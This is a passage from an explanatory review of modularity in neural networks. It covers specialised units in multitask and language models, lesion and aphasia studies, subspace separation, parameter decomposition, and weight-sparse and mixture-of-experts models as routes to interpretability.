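In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those that neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Every network had to learn all 20. To find out which tasks a unit contributed to, they measured how much its activity varied between trials of each task. For tasks A and B, the unit's fractional task variance is

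FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

The value is 1 for a unit whose activity varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Many units fell into clusters whose members were active in the same tasks, and lesioning a cluster mainly impaired performance on those tasks.

The clusters appeared when the units' curve *f* was softplus, a smoothed ReLU that never gives negative activity, but not when it was tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 tasks, using networks of 256 units. They concentrated on two tasks with no computation in common, pointing away from a stimulus and pointing to the stronger of two stimuli. They counted a unit as specialised if its activity had more than three times as much variance in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of softplus units but only 30% of tanh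 units were specialised. Dorrell and colleagues found that a ban on negative activity favours specialised units, which might explain the difference, but their theory also assumes a penalty on activity.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for steps that several tasks have in common. They found that networks reused patterns of changing activity, which they called dynamical motifs, across tasks. For example, tasks that required remembering a direction all used the same ring of stable states, with a point on the ring for each direction. In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its motif. Whole tasks may therefore be the wrong functions to assign to parts of these networks, as video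 games were for parts of Jonas and Kording's microprocessor.

Driscoll and colleagues also suspected that tanh networks had a similar organisation that did not line up with their units. Saha and colleagues set out to test this.

### Four domains in language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

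*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models divide their work as the human brain does. The study used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Each domain corresponds to a known brain network, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested on people in scanners.

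Every task consisted of pairs of problems that were almost identical but had different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each unit in the feed-forward networks, Han and colleagues estimated how much it contributed to the correct answer:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the unit's activity. A unit scores zero if its activity stays the same when 15 changes to 16, or if it doesn't influence the answer. The units selected for each task are the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

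Researchers listed units for each task and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They then lesioned the units on one task's list and tested the model on another task.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
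|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning, but the general pattern appeared in all six models. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

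The average overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. For lists of equal length, this means that two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their most important units, and two tasks in different domains about 6%, which is still about 60 times as many as two random lists of that length would share. Tasks in the same domain therefore tend to use partly overlapping groups of units rather than a single common set. The division between domains was sharpest among the highest-scoring units. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of units, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

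Han and colleagues checked whether the tasks themselves could have produced the pattern. They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its units separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups based on units agreed with the four domains at 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of prompt similarity.

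These comparisons did not account for the fact that all the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. A unit that helps to produce numbers could therefore score highly on all of them without doing any arithmetic. GPT-2 is a poor check on this because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little difference in its answers to attribute to particular units.

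The method of lesioning also favours small effects between domains. Han and colleagues did not switch the units off. They gave each one the activity it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. A unit that tracks whether a noun is plural should have almost the same activity for "86 + 15 =" as for "86 + 16 =", so the swap hardly changes it, even if arithmetic needs it. A unit that represents the second number, by contrast, now pushes the model towards a wrong answer. For one model, they repeated the test by setting the units to zero:

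| Domain | Loss within the domain, activity swapped | Loss within the domain, activity set to zero | Loss in other domains, activity set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The units still mattered more within their own domains, so the specialisation is real, but the losses were much smaller than the headline results suggest.

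The choice of units has the same bias, and setting units to zero doesn't remove it. Unit K in the lamp network was necessary but always active, so it would score zero on any pair of problems. The method therefore finds units that respond to the difference between two problems and misses units that every problem needs.

This may explain why lesioning the language units did so little harm to performance on other tasks. The model has to read the reasoning problems too, so it would probably have failed them if it had lost its ability to read. Either other units took over, or the lesioned units had a narrower role than reading. Han and colleagues scored units only at the last token before the answer, so many of their language units may have helped to choose the form of the next word, such as "stand" or "stands".

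Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation does not require the brain's need to save energy, since nothing in a language model's training penalises active units. This follows from their results. They also suggest that separate units keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, but they did not test this by varying the amount of interference. They compare the similarity between brains and language models to the independent evolution of wings in bats and birds, and suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. This comparison is weakened by the fact that language models learn from human writing and could have picked up the brain's divisions from it.

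### Artificial aphasias

Han and colleagues treated language as one domain. Other researchers have asked whether language has separable parts by looking for lesions that make a model write like a person with aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's feed-forward network consists of 64 separate "experts" and a router sends every token to eight of them. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia, identified the components that contributed most to this training, and disabled the corresponding components in the original models.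 These lesions produced more aphasia-like results than random lesions of the same size, and the effects were more localised in the mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues recognise that the router might be partly responsible. The boundaries between experts are also part of the design, so the result doesn't show that training creates such boundaries.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, argue that matching a lesioned model to a type of patient can hide large differences between the two. They lesioned five models of about a billion parameters each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero, and scored the output for individual symptoms. Attention lesions caused at least one symptom in 57% of answers and feed-forward lesions in 59%, with slightly different mixtures of symptoms. Lesions in early layers caused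 more problems with grammar and meaning, and those in later layers more with fluency and the forms of words. The effects of some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but overall the mixtures of symptoms were very different from those of patients. In a model with seven billion parameters, lesioning a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal would produce each type of aphasia. A classifier trained on patients' speech judged how the lesioned model retold *Cinderella* or explained how to make a sandwich. The search worked in three steps:

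1. Remove each head by itself and rank the heads by how much the answer resembles the target type.
2. Remove heads together, in that order, until the classifier gives the target type a probability above a half.
3. Restore any heads whose removal turns out to be unnecessary.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. But lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the share expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more like one type of aphasia, it usually made it more like the other too. The paper therefore calls the functions "densely entangled".

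It also claims to have isolated them in distinct circuits, but its own tests contradict this. On other prompts, the lesioned models showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, although their language was generally impaired. The search seems to have found sets of heads that happened to push one answer over the classifier's threshold, rather than parts with a consistent function.

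Directions in the model's activity carried over better. The researchers subtracted the model's average activity while reading healthy speakers' transcripts from its average while reading those of one type of patient. Adding this direction to an intact model's activity made it write like that type of patient. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended type in about two thirds of the answers that were not garbled. The Broca and Wernicke directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.90. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because both directions start from the same healthy average, which would give a cosine of 0.5 even if the three averages were equally far apart.

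The division between domains that Han and colleagues found is compatible with entanglement within language, because both types of aphasia are language disorders and would fall within a single domain. The brain's language network likewise has clear outer boundaries but no region that specialises in syntax.

### Mixed units with separate functions

The network whose units had the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* mixed two functions equally. A rotation can mix them in any proportion, depending on its angle θ, and still keep them perfectly separable:

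*h*₁ = *a* cos θ − *b* sin θ

*h*₂ = *a* sin θ + *b* cos θ

If the rotation angle θ is 0°, each unit represents one quantity. If θ is 30°, the activities are *h*₁ = 0.87*a* − 0.5*b* and *h*₂ = 0.5*a* + 0.87*b*, so ablating either unit affects both tasks. Both quantities can still be recovered from the two units together, since 0.87*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ equals *a* and 0.87*h*₂ − 0.5*h*₁ equals *b*. Removing the direction for *b* leaves activities of 0.87*a* and 0.5*a*, from which the first task can still recover *a* exactly. With hundreds of units, a rotation can spread both quantities over all of them.

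Sometimes no rotation can separate the functions. Suppose two units have activities *h*₁ = *a* + *b* and *h*₂ = *b*. Then *a* affects only the first unit while *b* affects both equally, so their directions are 45° apart. Rotations preserve angles, so none can place these directions on perpendicular axes. A more general linear map can separate *a* and *b* by computing *h*₁ − *h*₂, which equals *a*, and keeping *h*₂, which equals *b*.

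Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by the map that an investigator needs to separate two functions:

- **Permutation:** sorting the units into groups is enough.
- **Orthogonal:** the activity has to be rotated first.
- **Invertible:** the map may also stretch and skew the activity, as long as it loses no information.

A rotation can separate any functions that a permutation can, and an invertible map can separate any that a rotation can. For each of these three kinds of map, a program searches for one that divides the network's activity into one part for each task and a remainder. Saha and colleagues then run the network with one part set to zero at every time step and measure its accuracy on both tasks.

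They score the result with a double dissociation index. This is the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. One set of networks, for example, was trained on the Mante task from neuroscience, which requires reporting either the direction or the colour of moving dots, depending on a signal. The table gives the average accuracy of ten such networks with an invertible map.

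| Part set to zero | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

The intended losses are 36 and 31 percentage points and the unintended ones are 4 and 3, so the index is about 0.28. This is fairly high for a test with two possible answers per question, because guessing would score 50% and the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

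For pointing away from a stimulus and pointing to the stronger of two, the results were:

| Parts | Tanh network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units, chosen by task variance | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Subspaces found by a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Searching for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore has parts that specialise in the two tasks, even though its units do not. The exact scores are less reliable. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from an imperfect search. The 0.47 matches the best result from a range of settings, and choosing the best result tends to give a higher score than a fresh test would.

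### Could the map create the separation?

In a single layer, an invertible map can separate almost any two outputs. Suppose one output depends on a weighted sum *u* of the units' activities and another on a different weighted sum *v*. Unless *v* is a multiple of *u*, some invertible map makes *u* one coordinate and *v* another. Setting *u* to zero then disrupts the first output and leaves the second unchanged, however much the calculations that produced them overlap. A dissociation in a single layer might therefore mean only that the two outputs are different.

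The recurrent networks are a harder test because the altered activity feeds back into the network at every step. If the network used *u* to compute the next value of *v*, setting *u* to zero would soon impair performance on both tasks. Saha and colleagues also ran several controls. In the table, "nested tasks" means that one task was the other with an added delay, and "partly shared tasks" means that one also required the network to ignore some of its input.

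| Test of invertible maps | Index |
|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks, tanh | 0.47 |
| Nested tasks, tanh | 0.00 |
| Partly shared tasks, tanh | 0.002 |
| Mante task, learned map | 0.26 |
| Mante task, random maps with the same amount of stretching | 0.001 |
| Mante task, maps trained on shuffled answers | 0.01 |

The nested and partly shared tasks are the most convincing controls. Even with the correct answers, the same freedom and its choice of settings, the search could not separate tasks that need the same computation. The random and shuffled maps are weaker controls. They rule out separation by luck, but training a map on meaningless answers does not steer it towards the parts that either task depends on.

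The Mante task also shows why the ablations are necessary. An older method finds the one direction that best predicts the motion and the one that best predicts the colour. The two directions were almost perpendicular and predicted their quantities well, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Rotations couldn't separate the two functions either. The subspaces that mattered had around 15 dimensions each and were not perpendicular.

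Removing the remainder lowered performance on both motion and colour by about 15 percentage points, so each ability relied on the remainder as well as on its own specialised part.

The evidence from image and language models is much weaker. The abstract states that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate under ablation. But in these models Saha and colleagues did not remove a subspace and watch an ability disappear. They tested which inputs lay close together in each subspace. They rendered each of 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and found every image's 99 nearest neighbours. In a model called Swin-Base, the style subspace found many more images of the same style than the content subspace did, and the reverse held for content:

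| Map | Same-style neighbours: style subspace relative to content subspace | Same-content neighbours: content subspace relative to style subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The results for sentences were similar. One subspace grouped sentences with the same grammatical template, and the other grouped paraphrases. However, paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match.

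Like probing, this shows that the information is present in a separable form, but not that the model uses it in that form. A flexible map also succeeds most easily in this setting, because it doesn't have to account for feedback. Some maps stretched the activity about 10,000 times as much in one direction as in another, so they could magnify differences that might barely affect the model itself.

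The controls address part of this worry. With randomly shuffled labels, the ratios fell to about 1. The method also failed to separate an image's content from the digit it showed, which is the correct result because the content determines the digit. ResNets, an older family of image models, showed little separation of style from content. The test can fail, then, but it may succeed whenever a layer contains two independent kinds of information that a weighted sum can recover. A comparison with untrained networks would help show how much of the separation comes from learning. Saha and colleagues propose a more direct test, removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

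### What flows between the parts

These lesion studies show which abilities depend on a part, but none measured structural separation, meaning how weakly the part connects to the others. Researchers could measure it for groups of units by calculating Q or the n-cut from the weights. The ordinary weight graph can't be used to measure it for subspaces, because both subspaces use the same units and no cut between units can separate them.

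A graph redrawn with directions as nodes would still miss some interactions. For example, if two units have the activities tanh(*a* + *b*) and tanh(*a* − *b*), *a* can be read from half their sum. With *a* fixed at 1, raising *b* from 0 to 1 lowers this reading from 0.76 to 0.48. *b* changes the reading for *a* without any connection between the two directions, because the units' nonlinearity mixes them.

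The interference disappears if *a* and *b* are never active together. In the networks that learned many tasks, each trial involved only one task. Two subspaces in such a network could therefore show a perfect double dissociation and still interfere if the network had to perform both tasks at once. The Mante networks are a better test for interference because they received motion and colour at the same time.

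The studies also do not test encapsulation. Lesioning a group of units shows which tasks need the group, but encapsulation depends on what information the group uses. In a transformer, every feed-forward unit reads from the residual stream, to which all the earlier layers have added their results. This design does not prevent a unit that helps with physical reasoning from receiving information about people. Han and colleagues found that the units for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and later layers. To test encapsulation, researchers could change an irrelevant detail in a question about a falling vase, such as whether its owner is angry, and check whether the activity of the physical-reasoning units stays the same.

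## Whether a network's modules would be understandable

Even a separate, specialised and perfectly encapsulated module may be impossible to understand. Suppose a module takes 20 on–off inputs, produces one on–off output, and serves a single task. If its outputs follow no rule, the shortest description of what it does is a table of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. The networks that Filan and colleagues trained to memorise random labels had to store arbitrary outputs like these, and they were still clusterable.

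A module whose job fits in one sentence can still be hard to understand if its interface is too wide. In a small language model discussed below, each feed-forward unit only applies its activation function to a weighted sum, but that sum includes 768 numbers from the residual stream, and nobody can predict the result without knowing all of them. Programmers who practise information hiding deliberately keep interfaces narrow, but nothing in ordinary training keeps a network's interfaces narrow.

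Finally, there may be too many modules to understand. If a network had a million of them and each needed a ten-word description, the descriptions together would be about as long as a hundred novels. There would also be about 500 billion pairs of modules that might interact.

### Dividing the weights

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among a network's weights, but their masks had to keep or remove each weight entirely, and they had to choose in advance which functions to look for. Parameter decomposition avoids both restrictions by writing the weights as a sum of components, so that one weight can belong partly to several, and finding those components from how the network behaves on ordinary inputs.

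The network whose units had the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* shows how this works. We can split the weights that produce these activities in at least two ways, with each bracket on the right showing what one component contributes to the two units:

(*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*) = (*a* + *b*, 0) + (0, *a* − *b*)

(*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*) = (*a*, *a*) + (*b*, −*b*)

The first split has one component for each unit, and the second has one for each variable. When *b* is zero, the first split still needs both components, but the second needs only one. A method that minimises the number of components used per input will therefore choose the second split, which matches the network's two jobs.

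Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components to have three properties:

- They are faithful, meaning that they add up to the network's weights. The loss includes the squared difference between the two.
- Few of them are needed for any one input. The program estimates how much each component affects the output, adds up only the most important ones, and trains this partial network to give the same output as the whole.
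- They are simple. The loss penalises components that span more layers than necessary, or whose matrices have a higher rank (the number of independent directions that a matrix reads).

Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew. The first was like the network that stored five features as a pentagon, and the method found one component for each feature even though the features shared dimensions. The second network computed more functions than it had units, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the separate functions in both, with small errors. The team acknowledged that the results took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms. The method also uses a great deal of memory, because every component is as large as the whole network.

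*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three aims but changed the method. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, and random ablations test the predictions.

### A whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the tests harder and applied them to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method gives every subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token, then multiplies the subcomponent by a number *m*, where

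*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be fully or partly removed and the model's predictions should hardly change. Some values of *m* are random, and an adversarial search finds others that do as much damage as possible.

An easier test is to remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the predictions stay the same, but a worthless decomposition could pass it. Suppose we make one component for each training example, built only to give the right answer to that example, and call it important there and nowhere else. Each input then needs only one component, and a final component can make the sum equal the network's weights. This decomposition is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails the harder test, because switching on some of the components built for other examples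 would change the answer.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to and from activity. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 mattered at each token. In runs that allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This stability is encouraging because the number of features found with sparse autoencoders depends largely on the researchers' choices.

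Many of the subcomponents had roles that were easy to name. One responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". A pair that directed attention to recent tokens was spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of it. Others were harder to interpret. One became active in short stretches of text that seemed to need a closing mark, but the researchers could not work out which mark.

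The decomposition reproduces the model only roughly. The last column below shows what share of its training compute the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposition's.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

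The adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that changed the predictions completely. On a measure that is zero when two sets of predictions match, the difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is possible, but they do not aim for complete robustness because an adversary can exploit stray effects from parts that are hardly involved.

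### Larger models

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Later tests give reason for doubt. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own, which ties each component of the weights to a feature of the model's activity. They used an intruder test, in which a language model has to pick out the one passage in five that does not activate a component. Guessing would score 20%.

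| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so they may have tuned the older one less expertly. The two methods also have different aims. Cao and colleagues train their components to reproduce the output of the matrix under study, which gives a clearer training signal in a deep model than the final predictions do. But they dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and survive ablation in any combination, because including them gave mixed or worse results. Their components are easier to label, but there is less evidence that the network's calculation divides into those components.

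The largest model in these studies has eight billion parameters, but nobody has decomposed all of them. The largest model in which Cao and colleagues decomposed every attention and feed-forward matrix was GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. They set the number of components in advance at 6,144 for each of the 72 matrices, or 442,368 in total.

### Training networks to be understandable

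Researchers can train a network to have simpler parts instead of taking apart a finished one. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark's Brain-Inspired Modular Training (2023) was an early attempt. Like the spatial networks described earlier, it placed units in space and penalised long connections. It also swapped units to bring connected ones closer together. On small problems such as fitting formulas, the networks became sparse enough to draw, and a reader could see separate parts for separate pieces of a formula.

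Satvik Golechha and colleagues later rewarded networks directly for keeping their weights within clusters. They reported that the clusters used smaller and less overlapping circuits than those in ordinary networks. Both methods add a term to the loss that competes with accuracy, so a designer must decide how much accuracy to risk for a more modular network.

OpenAI researchers went further by removing nearly all of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), language models learned to predict Python code while the training program repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit in such a model receives a few numbers instead of hundreds, so this method directly addresses the problem of wide interfaces.

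Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

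One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its units detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check them all.

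Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. At a given size, sparser models were easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate the internal activity of ordinary ones, which might avoid the need to replace a capable model with a sparse one, but these results are preliminary.

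Finding a small circuit for a chosen task does not show that the rest of the network is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore sampled non-zero weights from the feed-forward layers without choosing a task first. They removed each weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

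| Model | Weights set to zero | Rule passes on the original text | Rule passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | About 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | About 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | None | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | None | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design, and in that comparison sparse training raised the rate about sixfold. Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in both sparse models had no rule that worked reliably. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Ordinary models may still have understandable parts despite their low rates, because single weights may be the wrong parts to examine, just as single units were in networks whose modules were subspaces.

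### What experts make easier to explain

Mixture-of-experts models already have separate parts, because designers build them in to save computation. The model that Wang and colleagues lesioned uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, although a computer still has to store the rest.

The model has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so researchers have 1,024 ready-made parts to test. Wang and colleagues removed one expert at a time and measured the change in accuracy on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to map which experts mattered for which features of grammar. They did the same with groups of units in an ordinary model that had the same number of layers and was trained on the same text. They found that the mixture model's map was more localised and easier to interpret.

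A map of this kind shows where to look but doesn't explain how an expert works. Gao and colleagues point out that mixture models are not sparse in their sense, because nearly all the weights are non-zero. Each expert is an ordinary, densely connected network, so it can store overlapping features and have a wide interface, as a larger network can.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead makes its model pass every prediction through a layer of concepts that people can read, according to its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. The company's *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that larger models of this kind separate concepts more cleanly. Size has been an obstacle for sparse weights, but if independent researchers confirm this claim, it need not be one for built-in concepts. Readable concepts in one layer would still not make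 the calculations before that layer readable.

### No modules, or too many

In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability can succeed. They argue that complex systems are hard to reduce to simple mechanisms, and that a very large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting from the system's high-level properties instead.

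This objection could mean that large networks have no modules, or that they have too many. If there are none, unlimited time wouldn't help, because the parts have no separate jobs to describe. If there are too many, researchers could understand any one module but never all of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that decomposition depends on the first claim being false. They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and note that the existence of such mechanisms outside toy models is a philosophical assumption. Their results count against the extreme version of the claim, since about 2% of the subcomponents in use were enough for tolerable predictions at any given token. But with only those subcomponents, the model did no better than it had 12% of the way through training. The lost performance may come from flaws in the method, or the abilities that the model learned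 later may not divide so neatly. Better decompositions of the same model would help to settle this, because they should recover more of the lost performance only if the method was at fault.

The second claim is harder to dismiss. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 subcomponents in use among roughly 28 million weights. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* notes that the largest models have more than a trillion parameters. At the same ratio, a trillion weights would contain about 350 million subcomponents, and spending one minute reading about each would take nearly 700 years. Nobody has decomposed a model anywhere near that size, so the true ratio could be very different.

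Explaining how the modules work together takes longer still. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >". The model still predicted the bracket when they kept only 14 subcomponents and removed the rest, but those 14 failed completely when an adversary could partly restore the others. For the same prediction made after "u" instead of "v", the circuit they found under adversarial testing had 162 subcomponents. A short explanation can therefore describe the main mechanism correctly and still leave out most of what the prediction depends on.

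Interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to deal with the large number of components. Language models already label components in these studies, and Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the tracing of circuits too. They also suggest decomposing a model only for the inputs of interest and describing it at several levels of detail. Automation would help people find the relevant modules, but 350 million correct labels alone would not enable anyone to understand the model as a whole.

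Engineers understand a processor like the one Jonas and Kording studied by thinking about its larger parts rather than every transistor at once. To be understood in the same way, a network would need modules made of smaller modules. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents into larger components, but they did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it in their analysis. For understanding a large network, whether it has useful modules at these higher levels may matter more than how many it has at the lowest level.

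He et al. recommend working both from the top down and from the bottom up. They follow the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. To study deception in a language model, for example, researchers would first have to define what counts as lying for the model, then ask how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and only then look for the parts responsible. He et al. say that much interpretability research has started with the parts.

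The comparison with flocks of birds bears on Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could discover this rule by studying a single bird, but it is short and describes what each bird does and what information it needs from the others. Complex behaviour can therefore have a simple mechanism, though researchers may have to study the interactions to find it. The example doesn't show that language models follow such simple rules, and a system can be complex because its parts all follow different rules.

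### What a person could predict or repair

Understanding a network's modules can help researchers predict its mistakes. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits determines whether to close a list in code with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. A high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, for example, but only 0.02 among 100. When they tested longer lists, the full sparse model often failed to close them correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, although the researchers had not examined their circuits.

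Most current explanations do not support such exact predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. The diagrams do help researchers predict the effect of a lesion. When the researchers removed the first of two attention steps that carry information about the opening bracket, the probability of the correct closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the second lowered it to 0.02 and made the model favour other kinds of bracket.

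Bushnaq and colleagues also edited their model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict the letter "o", which completes a surprised face. Colons have many other uses, so a rule that applied to every colon would have changed much more than emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to the weights. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but did more damage elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. They had also chosen a task for which the model had unusually specialised subcomponents. Ordinary training is therefore still the better way to change a behaviour when labelled examples are plentiful. Understanding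 the modules is more useful when examples are scarce, or when someone needs to know what the change will do.

The two approaches can also work together. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon study of the same model, used the labels to decide which subcomponents to train. Its results improved immediately when the author trained just the subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.
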